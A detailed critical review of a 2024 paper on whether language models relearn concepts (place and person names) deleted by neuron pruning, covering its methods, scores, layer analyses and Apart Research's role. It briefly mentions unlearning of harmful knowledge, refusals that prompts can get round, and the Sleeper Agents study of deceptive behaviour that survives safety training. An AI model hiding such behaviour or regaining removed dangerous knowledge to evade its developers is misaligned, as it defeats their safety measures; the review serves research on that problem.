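# Lo, Cohen and Barez on Language Models Relearning Concepts Removed by Pruning

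## The paper, its question and its link to Apart Research

Lo, Barez and Cohen (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, asked whether a concept stays gone after someone deletes the neurons that carry it from a language model and then trains the model again. In the three small models they tested, the concept came back, and the models regained most of their lost performance after two passes through the training data. They concluded that permanent removal is hard, and that anyone who deletes unsafe concepts from a model should watch for their return.

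In this paper, a concept is a labelled category of words. The researchers mainly studied the names of places and repeated part of the work with the names of people. Place names are harmless, but they stood in for knowledge that developers might want to remove from a model. How far the findings apply to such knowledge depends largely on how well place names represent it.

### Neurons, pruning and unlearning

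A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers. Each layer of the model then computes a new list from the previous one. A neuron is one position in such a list. The seminar notes in Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation* define a neuron more generally as a unit that takes in all the values from the previous layer and outputs one value. That value, the neuron's activation, depends on the token the model is processing and on the weights, which are the adjustable numbers that connect one layer to the next. Of the three models in the experiment, DistilBERT and DistilGPT2 each have six layers above the input layer, and GPT-2 has twelve.

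Some neurons activate in a pattern that people can interpret. If a neuron's activation is high on "Delhi", "Ghana" and "Cornwall" and low on nearly everything else, it presumably has something to do with places. A concept neuron is one whose average activation differs strongly between words that express a concept and words that do not. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts, so deleting one to remove a single concept damages the others too.

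Training adjusts a model's weights until it does better on examples. Models like these are trained in two stages. Pretraining on a large body of text gives them a general command of language, and fine-tuning on a smaller set of examples then adapts them to one job. The job here was named entity recognition, which means marking the words in a text that name persons, locations, organisations or other entities. An epoch is one pass through the training examples.

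Pruning means deleting neurons by setting their weights to zero. The technique dates from the 1980s and was first used to make networks smaller and faster. Engineers who prune for that purpose usually train the network again afterwards so that the remaining neurons make up for the loss. Someone who prunes to remove a concept wants it to stay removed, but the same retraining can bring it back. Lo and colleagues call this recovery neuroplasticity, a term from brain science.

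Unlearning is the broader effort to remove particular knowledge or abilities from a trained model. Ideally, the model would then behave as if its developers had never trained it on the unwanted material. Retraining from scratch is far too expensive to repeat for every deletion, so practical methods only approximate this result. *Probing Knowledge Recovery in Unlearned Models* lists several uses for unlearning: removing harmful knowledge, removing personal or copyrighted information, and correcting mistakes.

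Safety researchers care most about removing harmful knowledge. Deeb and Roger are motivated by the risk that people will misuse what models know about carrying out cyberattacks, creating bioweapons and manipulating people. A developer can train a model to refuse questions on these subjects, but the knowledge stays in the weights, where a clever prompt or further training may still reach it. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* adds the risk of an AI system whose own aims have gone wrong. It proposes removing knowledge of known software vulnerabilities, persuasion strategies and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), and even the idea that a misaligned system might gain by faking good behaviour. The proposal exempts systems that do defensive work in those fields and assumes at least basic monitoring of the model's written reasoning.

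Neuron pruning looks like a direct way to do all this. If a concept sits in a set of neurons that researchers can find, they can cut those neurons, leave the rest of the model alone and keep an exact record of what they cut. For this to work, those neurons must hold nearly all of the concept, and the remaining neurons must not be able to come to represent it when the model is retrained. The second condition is easy to underrate, because a test straight after the deletion cannot detect a change that happens during later retraining. Retraining is common, since companies fine-tune their models for new tasks and anyone with a copy of the weights can do the same.

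Deeb and Roger write that it has historically been unclear whether unlearning methods remove information from the weights or only make it harder to access. *Probing Knowledge Recovery in Unlearned Models* points out that low scores on the forbidden material do not settle this, because a model that has only suppressed its knowledge would also score low. Retraining the model and seeing what returns is one way to investigate further, but it is not conclusive either, because the model can also learn a concept afresh from the retraining data.

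### From a hackathon to the ACL

The project came out of a programme for newcomers to AI safety. Apart Research is a remote-first organisation in the field that runs weekend hackathons, or research sprints, and moves promising participants on to longer projects. In a funding request from about the time the paper appeared, it reported running 17 sprints in 2023, with more than 1,000 participants and over 170 projects. Its fellowship, Apart Lab, ran online for three to six months. Fellows led their own research and were first authors on the resulting papers, while Apart provided mentors and project management.

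Michelle Lo entered one of these hackathons in January 2023. Its subject was mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a network does by taking its inner workings apart, and it drew 15 projects. Lo, in *Automated Identification of Potential Feature Neurons*, proposed a method in three steps:

1. Take the 20 texts that activate a neuron most, and keep the neuron if the key words in them are close in meaning.
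2. Swap in words of similar meaning, to see whether the neuron responds to the meaning and not just to one particular word.
3. Have GPT-3, a language model, describe what the words have in common.

The entry came third in the judge's choice. Neel Nanda, the interpretability researcher who judged the event, liked the word-swapping but thought the descriptions missed nuance. One neuron Nanda had looked at responded to the digit in "Page: 1" in a specific document format, a much narrower pattern than the one described in Lo's entry. Nanda also wrote that the method seemed to take little account of the words around the key word.

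In the acknowledgements of the 2024 paper, Lo and colleagues thank Esben Kran of Apart for organising "the Interpretability hackathon" and credit Apart Lab with supporting the project. They do not specify which entry the paper grew from, but it fairly plainly resembles Lo's. Like that entry, it interprets a neuron through the words that activate it most and compares those words by closeness of meaning. Nanda's objection therefore applies here too, to some extent: a handful of top words, without their sentences, is a rough guide to what a neuron does. The experiments needed little enough computing power for a project of this kind, as one full cycle of fine-tuning, pruning and eight epochs of retraining took about an hour on a single graphics card.

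Apart was also more closely involved in the paper than a host or funder would be. The programme for Foresight Institute's *Interpretability for Safety and Alignment*, a workshop talk that covered neuroplasticity among other subjects, lists Fazl Barez as co-director at Apart. Clement Neo, one of two people thanked for comments on a draft, had co-written another of the top entries at the January 2023 hackathon and by 2025 was a part-time research assistant at Apart. Such ties are fairly normal for a fellowship project, but they mean that Apart is describing its own work when it describes the paper.

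The preprint came out on 3 January 2024. Lo and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version that August in the *Findings* of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) meeting in Bangkok. *Findings* is a companion volume for submissions that reviewers considered solid but the organisers did not select for the main conference. Cohen and Barez swapped places in the author list between the two versions.

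The authors also narrowed the abstract in two places. In the preprint they wrote that they tracked concepts "during retraining"; in the ACL version they added "for named entity recognition tasks". They had also written that their findings demonstrate that models have "polysemantic capacities", meaning that single neurons can blend old and new concepts, and they now wrote that the findings suggest this. Both changes bring the wording closer to the evidence. The added phrase matters more, because a reader of the January abstract could easily have thought that the models had regained a concept in a general sense, when the authors had measured recovery during retraining on one labelling task.

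The rest of the abstract stayed the same, including some of its boldest wording. Lo, Cohen and Barez still write in the last sentence that their work "strongly" demonstrates the resilience of concept representations in large language models. They also still write that models regain performance *by* moving concepts to earlier layers and to neurons with similar meanings, though they are more careful about this causal claim in the preprint's limitations section. The title kept the word "large" as well, although the biggest of the preprint's three models is GPT-2, whose twelve-layer version has only about 124 million parameters and was tiny even by 2024 standards.

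### How Apart has presented the paper

Apart Research has done little to publicize the paper. An unofficial copy of its research page from June 2026 lists the paper by title and date in an index of 13 entries, seven of which, including this one, are labelled "Interpretability". The top of the page highlights two other papers. One is a benchmark of how well language models carry out cyberattacks, and the other is a 2023 study, co-authored by Barez, which found that techniques for editing facts in a model can have side effects that existing benchmarks miss. The 2023 study is closely related to the pruning paper, since both give reasons for caution about how far to trust an edit to a model.

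The other presentations are funding appeals that mostly give totals. In its 2025 fundraiser on Manifund, a site where projects seek charitable funding, Apart Research reported 22 peer-reviewed publications, two of them selected for oral presentation at the machine learning conference ICLR. It also said that "OpenAI's Superalignment team and other major AI labs" had cited its research, but it did not mention the relearning paper by name. In a funding post late that year, Apart Research again reported 22 publications, along with 105 fellows and 485 hackathon reports. The two papers it singled out were DarkBench, a benchmark of manipulative behaviour in chatbots, and a critique of the cybersecurity tests that Meta had used on its Llama models.

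Apart Research gave a longer account in its answer to a donor's questions during the 2025 campaign. The answer lists nearly sixty names of non-university organisations that have cited Apart's research, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK Health Security Agency, Ubisoft and the Space Telescope Science Institute. The number of separate organisations is somewhat smaller because some names overlap (Alibaba and Alibaba Group both appear, as do three versions of Meta's AI division). Apart did not match any of the names to a paper. For more detail it referred readers to its Impact Report V1.0 and, in the late-2025 post, to a spreadsheet of research statistics. If Apart has broken its totals down by paper, the breakdown is probably in one of those two documents. Neither the fundraiser, nor the answer to the donor, nor the late-2025 post names *Large Language Models Relearn Removed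 Concepts*.

Apart's silence doesn't show that it thought poorly of the paper. It explained in the same answer that most of its earliest papers were on mechanistic interpretability because a former research director was interested in it, and that much of its newer work is on evaluations and manipulative design. An organisation raising money will naturally emphasise its current agenda and its prizes. DarkBench had an oral presentation at ICLR and had led to an invitation to assist the EU AI Office, which made it a much stronger example for fundraising than a *Findings* paper about place names in GPT-2.

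The totals also reveal little about how often this paper has been cited, because they cover 22 publications and citations tend to be concentrated in a few works. Apart's index includes "Sleeper Agents", the widely discussed Anthropic-led paper of January 2024 on deceptive behaviour that survives safety training. If the list of citing bodies covers everything in the index, that paper alone might account for a large share of the names.

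Even an exact count of who cites Lo and colleagues would only measure attention. Researchers cite a paper to survey related work, borrow a method or disagree with it, and a list of their employers doesn't show which. To judge whether a pruned concept really comes back, a reader has to look at which neurons Lo and colleagues deleted, what they trained the model on afterwards, and what they counted as a return.

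## Deleting a concept and measuring its return

### Training, ranking and pruning

Lo and colleagues started with three pretrained models: DistilBERT (66 million parameters), DistilGPT2 (82 million) and GPT-2. They give GPT-2's size as 1.5 billion parameters, but that is the size of a larger version than the twelve-layer one in their results. They fine-tuned each model for three epochs on CoNLL-2003, a standard collection of Reuters news text with labels for persons, locations, organisations and miscellaneous names. The English training portion has 14,987 sentences and 7,140 labelled locations. The fine-tuned models are the "base models" in later comparisons.

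To find the neurons for location names, the researchers needed text with a concept label on each word. They took 5,000 lines of it from BERT ConceptNet, a dataset whose labels describe concepts that earlier researchers had found inside BERT, the model that DistilBERT is a smaller version of. They ran this text through each base model, recorded the activation of every neuron on every word, and scored each neuron with the formula

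r(z) = Σ |q(z) − q(z′)|

Here z is the concept, q(z) is the neuron's average activation on words labeled z, and the sum runs over every other label z′. Lo and colleagues use two labels, "location" and "not location", so the sum has one term, the gap between the two averages.

In an invented example, neuron A averages 0.9 on place names and 0.2 on other words, so it scores |0.9 − 0.2| = 0.7. Neuron B averages 3.0 on place names and 4.0 on other words, so it scores |3.0 − 4.0| = 1.0 and ranks higher. Most people would call A the place neuron, since B is active on everything and somewhat less active on places. The score doesn't depend on the direction of the gap. It also isn't adjusted for a neuron's usual range, so neurons with large activations tend to score higher. Lo and colleagues define a concept neuron as one that activates strongly on the concept's words, which is not quite what they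 measured.

They then sorted all the neurons into one list and pruned the top half. Counting the input layer, DistilBERT has seven layers of 768 neurons, or 5,376 in all, so this removed nearly 2,700. Because the cut-off is purely relative, half of any model's neurons count as concept neurons for any concept, however few the concept really occupies.

Finally, they retrained the pruned models on CoNLL-2003 with the same settings as before and measured performance after two, four, six and eight epochs.

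### What a high rank means

The ranking method comes from *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021), which distinguishes the information a neuron encodes from the information the model uses. A neuron's activation can differ between place names and other words even if nothing later in the network depends on the difference. The formula counts this difference whether or not the model uses it, so a high rank shows only that a neuron is associated with a concept.

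To test whether a multilingual version of BERT used the high-ranking neurons, Antverg and Belinkov changed the neurons' activations and checked whether the model's output changed in the right way. Altering neurons for tense, for example, should change "makes" to "made" and not to an unrelated word. Their ranking was better than two rival methods at finding neurons that the model used, but it also tended to include neurons that the model used for other attributes.

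They also tried setting neurons to zero, which worked badly. In most cases they could zero 200 to 400 of the 768 neurons in a layer without affecting the output. When errors appeared, the model mostly produced common words such as "and" or, when more neurons were zeroed, meaningless punctuation. In some cases zeroing the lowest-ranked neurons worked better than zeroing the highest-ranked ones. They worked on one layer at a time and studied grammar, so their findings don't carry over exactly to place names and whole-model pruning. But the findings give some reason to doubt that zeroing the top half of this ranking removes one concept and little else.

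Lo and colleagues checked the ranking in two ways. They built a second ranking with a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the concept from the activations, and their numbers changed by less than 1%. This supports the arithmetic, but a probe also detects encoded information, so the agreement doesn't show whether the model uses that information. They also looked at the words that most activate neurons at different ranks. One fairly high-ranking neuron has "Lithuanian", "Australian" and "Malaysian" among its top five words. The example from the very top of the ranking has "Outback", "Burger", "Fords", "Alignment" and "Universe". The researchers describe such neurons as clearly related to location, but the connection is hard to see in that list.

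### The scores

The table shows F1 scores at each stage. The scores in the three rows for random pruning and for location pruning scored on all entities are averages over three runs.

| Model | Neurons pruned | Entities scored | Base model | After pruning | 2 epochs | 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | Location | All | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilBERT | Location | Locations | 0.959 | 0.049 | 0.941 | 0.955 |
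| DistilBERT | Person | All | 0.938 | 0.037 | 0.905 | 0.921 |
| DistilBERT | Person | Persons | 0.965 | 0.020 | 0.947 | 0.949 |
| DistilGPT2 | Location | All | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2 | Random half | All | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT showed the most dramatic drop and recovery. Pruning cut its score from near the top of the scale almost to zero, and two epochs of retraining recovered about 98% of the loss. Six more epochs added little, and the model finished just short of its original score. Its scores on location names alone followed the same pattern, as did the results when the experiment was repeated with person names.

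DistilGPT2 is a much weaker example. It was poor at the task from the start, which Lo and colleagues attribute to its decoder-only design. It has to label each word without seeing what comes after it. Location pruning lowered its score by only about a tenth, so it had little to recover, and after two epochs it had passed the base model.

The preprint has no recovery scores for GPT-2, so the claim that performance returns quickly is based on two models with fewer than 100 million parameters each, and mostly on DistilBERT. In an appendix table for a single DistilGPT2 run, the recall and F1 columns mistakenly repeat DistilBERT's numbers exactly, so the three-run averages are the ones to use.

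### Whether pruning removed the concept

Lo and colleagues take the fall in DistilBERT's score as confirmation that they had removed important features. The fall is good evidence of that, but much weaker evidence that they had removed the concept of location, because the pruned model could no longer recognise anything else either.

After pruning, the model found only 15% of the labelled names in CoNLL-2003. Locations make up about 30% of those names, so it would still have found roughly 70% if pruning had removed only locations. Its precision was 0.019, meaning about 98 of every 100 names it marked were wrong. Given the size of the dataset, these two figures imply that it was marking close to one name for every word of text. The pruned model had stopped doing the task in any meaningful sense, whereas a model that had lost only the concept of place would presumably overlook "Delhi" or call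 it an organisation.

Pruning reduced recall more for location names (93%) than for names overall (84%), but it reduced precision less (96% compared with 98%) and F1 slightly less. Lo and colleagues' statement that the drop was even more pronounced for location names is therefore true of recall but not of precision or F1. On these numbers, the pruning did not target locations to any useful degree.

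Repeating the experiment with person names supports the same conclusion. Pruning for persons left DistilBERT with an overall F1 of 0.037, exactly the same score as pruning for locations in one of the individual runs, even though the two were meant to delete different concepts. The obvious test of selectivity would be to prune for locations and score the model on persons, then do the reverse, but Lo and colleagues don't report either score.

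These results are not very surprising, given that they deleted half of the model. A smaller cut might have been more selective, and a series of cuts of different sizes would have shown whether any of them made the model lose locations but keep persons. Barez has since worked with Gur-Arieh, Suslik and others on a finer method, described in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*. It splits a model's internal vectors into interpretable features and edits the directions in the parameters that encode the target concept, instead of deleting neurons.

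### The random-pruning baseline

Lo and colleagues compared deleting the top-ranked neurons in DistilGPT2 with deleting the same number at random. Random pruning lowered F1 from 0.443 to 0.219, a loss of 51%, while concept pruning lowered it from 0.434 to 0.385, a loss of 11%. If the top-ranked neurons were the ones that matter for recognising names, deleting them should have lowered F1 more than random pruning did.

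They nevertheless read the baseline as support for their account. They point out that the randomly pruned model recovered more slowly, reaching only 0.330 after two epochs, which they say is expected because "random neurons likely do not capture coherent concepts critical for NER" (named entity recognition). They conclude that rapid recovery is specific to pruning concept neurons.

This reading doesn't hold up. If random neurons are less critical to the task, losing them should do less harm, not several times more. The point about speed is doubtful too. In the first two epochs, the randomly pruned model gained 0.111 and the concept-pruned model gained 0.069. The randomly pruned model took longer to return to its baseline because it had much further to go, and after eight epochs it scored slightly above that baseline. The comparison supports the more general claim that a small model can lose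 any half of its neurons and regain its performance with more training.

The position of the deleted neurons might explain the odd result. A random draw takes about half of every layer, including the input layer, on which all the others depend. Only about 1% of DistilGPT2's top-ranked location neurons were in its input layer, so concept pruning left that layer nearly intact. In DistilBERT, where concept pruning was catastrophic, the figure was 12%. Damage to the input layer could therefore account for much of the difference. If so, the size of the drop has little to do with place names in either model. Lo and colleagues did not test this. They would have needed a baseline that removed as many random neurons from each layer as concept pruning did, and to run it also on DistilBERT, which produced the main result.

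### Whether the model relearned it or learned it again

The experiment can't show that anything survived the deletion and helped the concept return, though the word "relearn" suggests this, because Lo and colleagues taught the pruned model the concept again with data that contained the answers. In each epoch, the model trained on the same 7,140 labelled locations that the base model had trained on. By the time it scored 0.941 on location names, it had trained on location labels more than 14,000 times.

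Half of the neurons remained after pruning, along with whatever they had learned in pretraining, and some of that probably helped the model relearn the concept. If the pruned model learned to recognise places faster than the base model originally did, that would suggest it had a head start. But the researchers report the base model's score only at the end of its three epochs. It may have reached 0.915 after one or two, so the paper doesn't show whether relearning was any faster.

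Deeb and Roger later used a design that avoids the problem for facts. They retrain a model on some of the facts that someone tried to remove, then test it on others that it could not guess from the first set. Place names need a different version, because a model that has learned to label "Ghana" and "Cornwall" will also do better on "Delhi". A natural version would retrain the model only on persons and organisations, leaving location words out of the training signal. (Labelling places as ordinary words would train the model to ignore them.) If location recognition came back, the model could not simply have learned it from the new labels.

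A pruned model fine-tuned on text full of labelled places will end up recognising places, whether it remembers them or learns them from scratch, so the distinction makes no practical difference in that case. This is a fair warning to anyone who plans to prune a model and then retrain it on the original data, but it would apply equally to a model that had never known the concept. The distinction matters a good deal more for dangerous knowledge, because the person doing the retraining may not have the removed material to teach from.

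Extra training may also explain why DistilGPT2 ended at 0.507, well above its original 0.434. Lo and colleagues suggest that neuroplasticity might improve performance, but the base model had trained for only three epochs and the retrained one for eleven in total, so the base model may not have finished learning. DistilBERT, which had much less room to improve, showed no such gain. Training an unpruned DistilGPT2 for eight more epochs would have been an easy way to test this, but the researchers report no such run.

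Lo and colleagues also do not state whether they held the pruned weights at zero during retraining. They describe multiplying the weights once by a mask of ones and zeros. Ordinary training then adjusts every weight, including those at zero, unless the programmer reapplies the mask after each step. A neuron with zeros on all its incoming and outgoing connections generally gets no training signal and stays inactive, but one with zeros on only one side can become active again. Lo and colleagues write that the concept moved to the "remaining neurons", and they calculate each layer's share of location neurons over the neurons they had not pruned, which suggests that the pruned ones stayed inactive. Yet they also write in the abstract that they tracked the concept "in pruned neurons during retraining", and their pseudocode has a step for neurons that are both on the pruned list and on the list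 of those that carry the concept afterwards, which would be impossible if the deletion were permanent. If some pruned neurons did become active again, part of the concept's apparent move to other neurons would be the original neurons recovering.

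## Where the concept reappeared

Lo and colleagues claim that the concept of location moved to earlier layers, into neurons that already held related concepts, and that those neurons became polysemantic. Their evidence comes mainly from saliency and similarity scores, since a recovered F1 score doesn't show which neurons now carry the concept.

### The two scores

Saliency is a neuron's position in the ranking that the researchers also used for pruning. They divided the ranked list into groups of 100 neurons and scored each group from 0 to 1 by its position. The top 100 neurons scored 1.0, and any neuron above 0.5 counted as salient.

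A neuron can rank high while responding only weakly to places, because the ranking is relative to other neurons. In one retrained model, Lo and colleagues report a saliency of 0.649 for a sample of four neurons from layer 1. Those neurons' top words are "deepest", "scary", "Half" and "tests".

Similarity measures how closely a neuron's concept after retraining matches its concept before pruning. The researchers take the five words that activate the neuron most at each stage and turn each word into a vector (a list of numbers) with Word2Vec, an older technique that gives similar vectors to words used in similar contexts. They average each set of five vectors and compute the cosine of the angle between the two averages. A result of 1 means that the averages point in the same direction, and −1 means that they point in opposite directions. Lo and colleagues infer a meaningful relationship between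 the old and new concepts when the result is above 0.5.

### Earlier layers, or fewer late neurons

In DistilBERT, the last layer's share of the salient neurons fell from 22.1% to 9.0%, while layer 4's share rose from 13.5% to 20.1%. These figures must show how the salient neurons divide among the layers, because each column adds up to 100, although Lo and colleagues describe them as the percentage of each layer's neurons that are salient. The difference matters because pruning removed far more neurons from some layers than from others. The middle column below is calculated from the published shares.

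| DistilBERT layer | Salient neurons, base model | All neurons left after pruning | Salient neurons, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (input) | 12.3% | 16% | 9.0% |
| 1 | 11.4% | 17% | 13.5% |
| 2 | 10.4% | 18% | 16.3% |
| 3 | 11.4% | 17% | 16.3% |
| 4 | 13.5% | 15% | 20.1% |
| 5 | 19.0% | 10% | 16.0% |
| 6 | 22.1% | 6% | 9.0% |

Pruning removed nearly 600 of the 768 neurons in layer 6 but fewer than 370 in layer 4. Layer 6 had about 6% of the remaining neurons but ended up with 9% of the salient ones. Relative to its remaining neurons, layer 5 had the most location neurons after retraining, and layers 4 and 6 were about equal. Pruning therefore explains most of the apparent move away from the last layer, because the concept could only return in neurons that still worked, and few of those were in layer 6.

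Lo and colleagues also plot each layer's average saliency over the course of retraining. Pruning distorts these averages too. The surviving neurons were the bottom half of the old ranking, so their average score was about 0.25. If the deleted neurons now rank at the bottom, the survivors fill the top half and average about 0.75 before any retraining. A general rise is therefore not a sign of relearning, but a rise in some layers relative to others might be. In DistilBERT, layer 4 rose more than layers 5 and 6, though those two still had the most salient neurons. In DistilGPT2, layer 5 rose more than layer 6, most other layers hardly changed, and the earliest ones fell. If this is real movement, it is a shift of only a layer or two near the output end of the network.

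Lo and colleagues list five of the most salient new location neurons after two epochs of retraining, and none are in early layers. Each layer has 768 neurons, so the index numbers place four of the five in layer 6 and the other in layer 5.

The GPT-2 results partly contradict the claim that the concept moves to earlier layers. The last layer's share of the salient neurons rose from 0.8% to 11.2%, the largest of any layer. A large rise was to be expected, because pruning had removed few neurons from that layer and it held around 14% of those that survived. The shares of the four layers before it fell, while layer 3's rose by about two percentage points. Lo and colleagues' description of the result as a roughly even spread is fair, but such a spread doesn't support the claim.

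The preprint's tables give different starting figures for DistilGPT2. Before any pruning, the model's last layer has 25.8% of the salient neurons in the table for concept pruning, but 7.0% in the table for random pruning.

The columns of the concept-pruning table are probably swapped. In the random-pruning table, every "before" percentage corresponds to a whole number of neurons out of 2,700, and every "after" percentage to a whole number out of 1,300. Those totals make sense because 2,700 is about half of the model's neurons and 1,300 is about half of those left after pruning. In the concept-pruning table, the "before" percentages fit a total of 1,300 and the "after" percentages fit 2,700. If its columns are swapped back, the last layer's share starts at 7.8%, close to the 7.0% in the random-pruning table, and ends at 25.8%. The "dramatic" decrease that Lo and colleagues report for this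 layer would then be a large increase. The swap would also mean that pruning removed a single neuron from DistilGPT2's input layer, rather than the 1% of salient neurons that the printed table implies.

It would also weaken the contrast Lo and colleagues draw with random pruning, after which they say the early and middle layers capture the concept less strongly. With the columns the right way round, the final shares after concept pruning and random pruning are within about three percentage points of each other in every layer from 2 to 6. Only layer 1 clearly differs (15.8% against 5.9%). Random pruning also produced the clearest real movement in the preprint, which was towards the output. The last layer's share rose from 7.0% to 28.3%, and uneven deletion can't explain the rise because random pruning removes about half of every layer. The movement was presumably towards the output because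 the last layer feeds directly into the labelling decision.

The researchers also tested whether a broad concept returns after its parts are deleted. They pruned DistilBERT's top neurons for the United States, Mexico and Canada, retrained it, and looked for "North America". They report that the concept came back, "albeit not to a significant extent". Most layers ended with an average saliency between 0.45 and 0.65, lower than in the location experiment. Saliency fell sharply in layer 6 and rose sharply in layer 5, so the concept again moved only one layer.

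The retraining data has labels for locations but none for North America, so this weaker result is the nearest thing in the preprint to a test of a concept that the labels don't teach directly. The test isn't clean, because many of the words involved still carry location labels, but the poor recovery fits the suspicion that the labels caused much of the recovery in the main experiment.

### Whether the neurons were primed

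Lo and colleagues suggest that the concept of location moved to neurons that were "primed" for it because they had held similar concepts. In DistilBERT, neurons with high saliency after retraining also tended to have high similarity. In DistilGPT2, most neurons scored above 0.5 on similarity regardless of their saliency, so a high similarity score doesn't identify the neurons that acquired the concept.

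The researchers qualify this claim in their limitations section. They write that the precise relationship is not clear, since most neurons score above 0.5 on both measures and vary widely within that region. They conclude only that pruned concepts "tend to" relocate to neurons that had captured similar concepts.

A high similarity score may also be the normal result of fine-tuning. *Flash Interpretability* (2025) compared the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B with the version fine-tuned to follow instructions and found that the word most strongly associated with a neuron was the same in 75.4% of cases. The paper's method reads the word from the neuron's weights, so the percentage isn't directly comparable with the similarity score. But if most neurons keep their old associations through ordinary training, a retrained neuron's similarity to its original state is little evidence of priming. To test for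 priming, Lo and colleagues would need to compare the words a neuron responded to before pruning with location words, which the similarity score doesn't do.

The person-name experiment is harder still to reconcile with priming. After eight epochs, average similarity was 0.925 in the input layer and 0.557 in layer 1, and it fell steadily to 0.107 in layer 5 and 0.043 in layer 6. (The table's caption places the highest similarity in the middle layers, but the table's numbers contradict this.) Average saliency, by contrast, was higher in layer 6 (0.872) than in layer 3 (0.759). The concept was therefore strongest in the layers whose neurons least resembled what they were before pruning. Within a layer, the more salient neurons could still be the more similar ones, but few neurons in layer 6 can have been very similar to what they were before, since the average there was 0.043.

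Later layers may simply change more in training. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) describes a comparable pattern in models trained to forget material, whose internal activity stayed almost the same through the first two-thirds of the layers and diverged sharply after that.

The five highly salient neurons mentioned above allow a more direct check on priming, and they give it little support. One responded to surnames such as "Wilcox" and "Peterson" before pruning, and to "Congo", "Delhi" and "Hague" afterwards. Another responded first to "Workers", "BioDefense" and "Regenerative", then to "Buckinghamshire", "Manitoba" and "Middlesex". The old words would not have marked these neurons out in advance as likely to represent location, although surnames are also names and a third neuron had "Everest" among its old words.

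The general idea that some components can act as backups is still sound. Gong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, describe dormant backups that look irrelevant while the model is intact but take over when someone removes a main component. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, give an example from the smallest GPT-2. They studied attention heads, the components that move information between words, on sentences such as "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to". One head normally helps supply "Rebecca" only when researchers disable the main heads. After three epochs of training on the task, it was doing the main heads' job, and its direct contribution to the right answer had risen from 0.4 to 1.8. This is better evidence for priming because the researchers knew before the training that the head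 was a backup.

### Neuron 4148 and mixed concepts

To show that neurons blend old and new concepts, Lo and colleagues follow neuron 4148, in layer 5 of DistilBERT. Its top words were:

- **Before pruning:** "1970", "Bronze", "Administrative", "Thoroughbred", "Egyptian"
- **After two epochs:** "Palestinian", "Maltese", "Egyptian", "Venezuelan", "Damascus"
- **After eight epochs:** "Maltese", "Malaysian", "Bronze", "Egyptian", "Nordic"

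Lo, Cohen and Barez read the last list as a mixture, with "Bronze" and "Egyptian" left from the old concept and the rest related to location. The neuron did change, but its first list was already mixed, so it was plausibly polysemantic before pruning, and "Egyptian" was already linked to a place. To show that retraining made neurons *more* polysemantic, the researchers would have had to count the concepts per neuron before and after, across many neurons.

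It is also doubtful that the new concept is location. In CoNLL-2003, adjectives of nationality such as "Maltese" count as miscellaneous names, not as locations. Of the words above, only "Damascus" is a location by that standard, and it had dropped out of the top five by the fourth epoch. The neuron may have learned something closer to nationality. A polysemantic neuron also has to represent unrelated concepts, and "Egyptian" and "Maltese" are related. "Bronze" may be unrelated to them, but it could also belong with "Egyptian" as a word for an ancient period.

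A neuron's top five words are too few to show whether it has relearned a concept. After eight epochs, the top five scores ranged from 1.0 down to 0.929, so a small change in activation could reorder the list or bring in a new word. "Bronze" was absent at two, four and six epochs and returned at eight. That might mean the neuron relearned an old concept, or only that the word had been just outside the top five. The same weakness affects the example from the person-name experiment, in which "exist" stayed at the top of the neuron's list while "Hoover" and "Spencer" joined it. A more convincing test would examine the neuron's whole range of activations, along with the sentences in which the words occur.

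### Later studies and larger models

Lo and colleagues expect their findings on redistribution to generalise beyond their three small models, partly because DistilGPT2 and GPT-2 gave similar results. The similarity is weak support, since DistilGPT2 is a compressed version of the same twelve-layer GPT-2.

Later work supports the finding that a model can keep or regain an ability while the neurons behind it change, but it weakens the case that pruning causes the change. In *Representational drift in a code model*, Wilam (2026) tracked the 5% of neurons that responded most to each of 169 elements of the Python language through the pretraining of OpenCoder-1.5B, with no neurons removed. These sets of neurons were still changing at the end of training, long after the model's performance had levelled off on the 16 elements where Wilam could measure it. Only 14% of the neurons in an early set were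 still in the final one. Removing the early set from the finished model did no clearly greater harm than removing random neurons.

Larger models show similar turnover. Wilam cites a study of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-7B in which the most important neurons for a set of facts overlapped by at most 10.2% between distant checkpoints. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) ranked neurons in models that send each word through only some of their parts. In one of these models, OLMoE, the correlation between the first and last rankings was 0.337. However, another study that Wilam reviews found that a core of a few dozen neurons for subject-verb agreement largely persisted.

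A concept's neurons can therefore change without any pruning. Lo and colleagues did not retrain an unpruned model, which would also have shown how much of the redistribution they found would have happened anyway. Pruning was probably responsible for some of it. Their retraining ran for about 15,000 steps at a peak learning rate one-fifteenth of OpenCoder's, so the drift should have been slower. Fine-tuning also doesn't necessarily move anything between layers. According to *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026), instruction tuning barely changed how the most influential neurons were spread over the layers of several model families, even in Gemma3, where it replaced many of those neurons.

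When the original components remain, the ability may return to them. Chhabra and colleagues trained GPT-2 on wrong names until it failed at the sentences about Mark and Rebecca, then retrained it on correct ones. The original heads resumed their earlier functions, and some new heads also contributed. This suggests that the concept in Lo and colleagues' models reappeared elsewhere because its original components had been pruned, not because retraining favours new locations.

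Early layers may matter for a different reason. In *Lost but not erased* (2026), researchers trained speech models on one language, then on another, and then on the first again. These models relearned the first language faster than models with no earlier training in it learned it, and replacing the earliest layers removed most of the advantage. This is evidence that traces of the first language survived and helped relearning. Lo and colleagues' design could not provide such evidence. But the traces were already in the early layers, so nothing had to move there.

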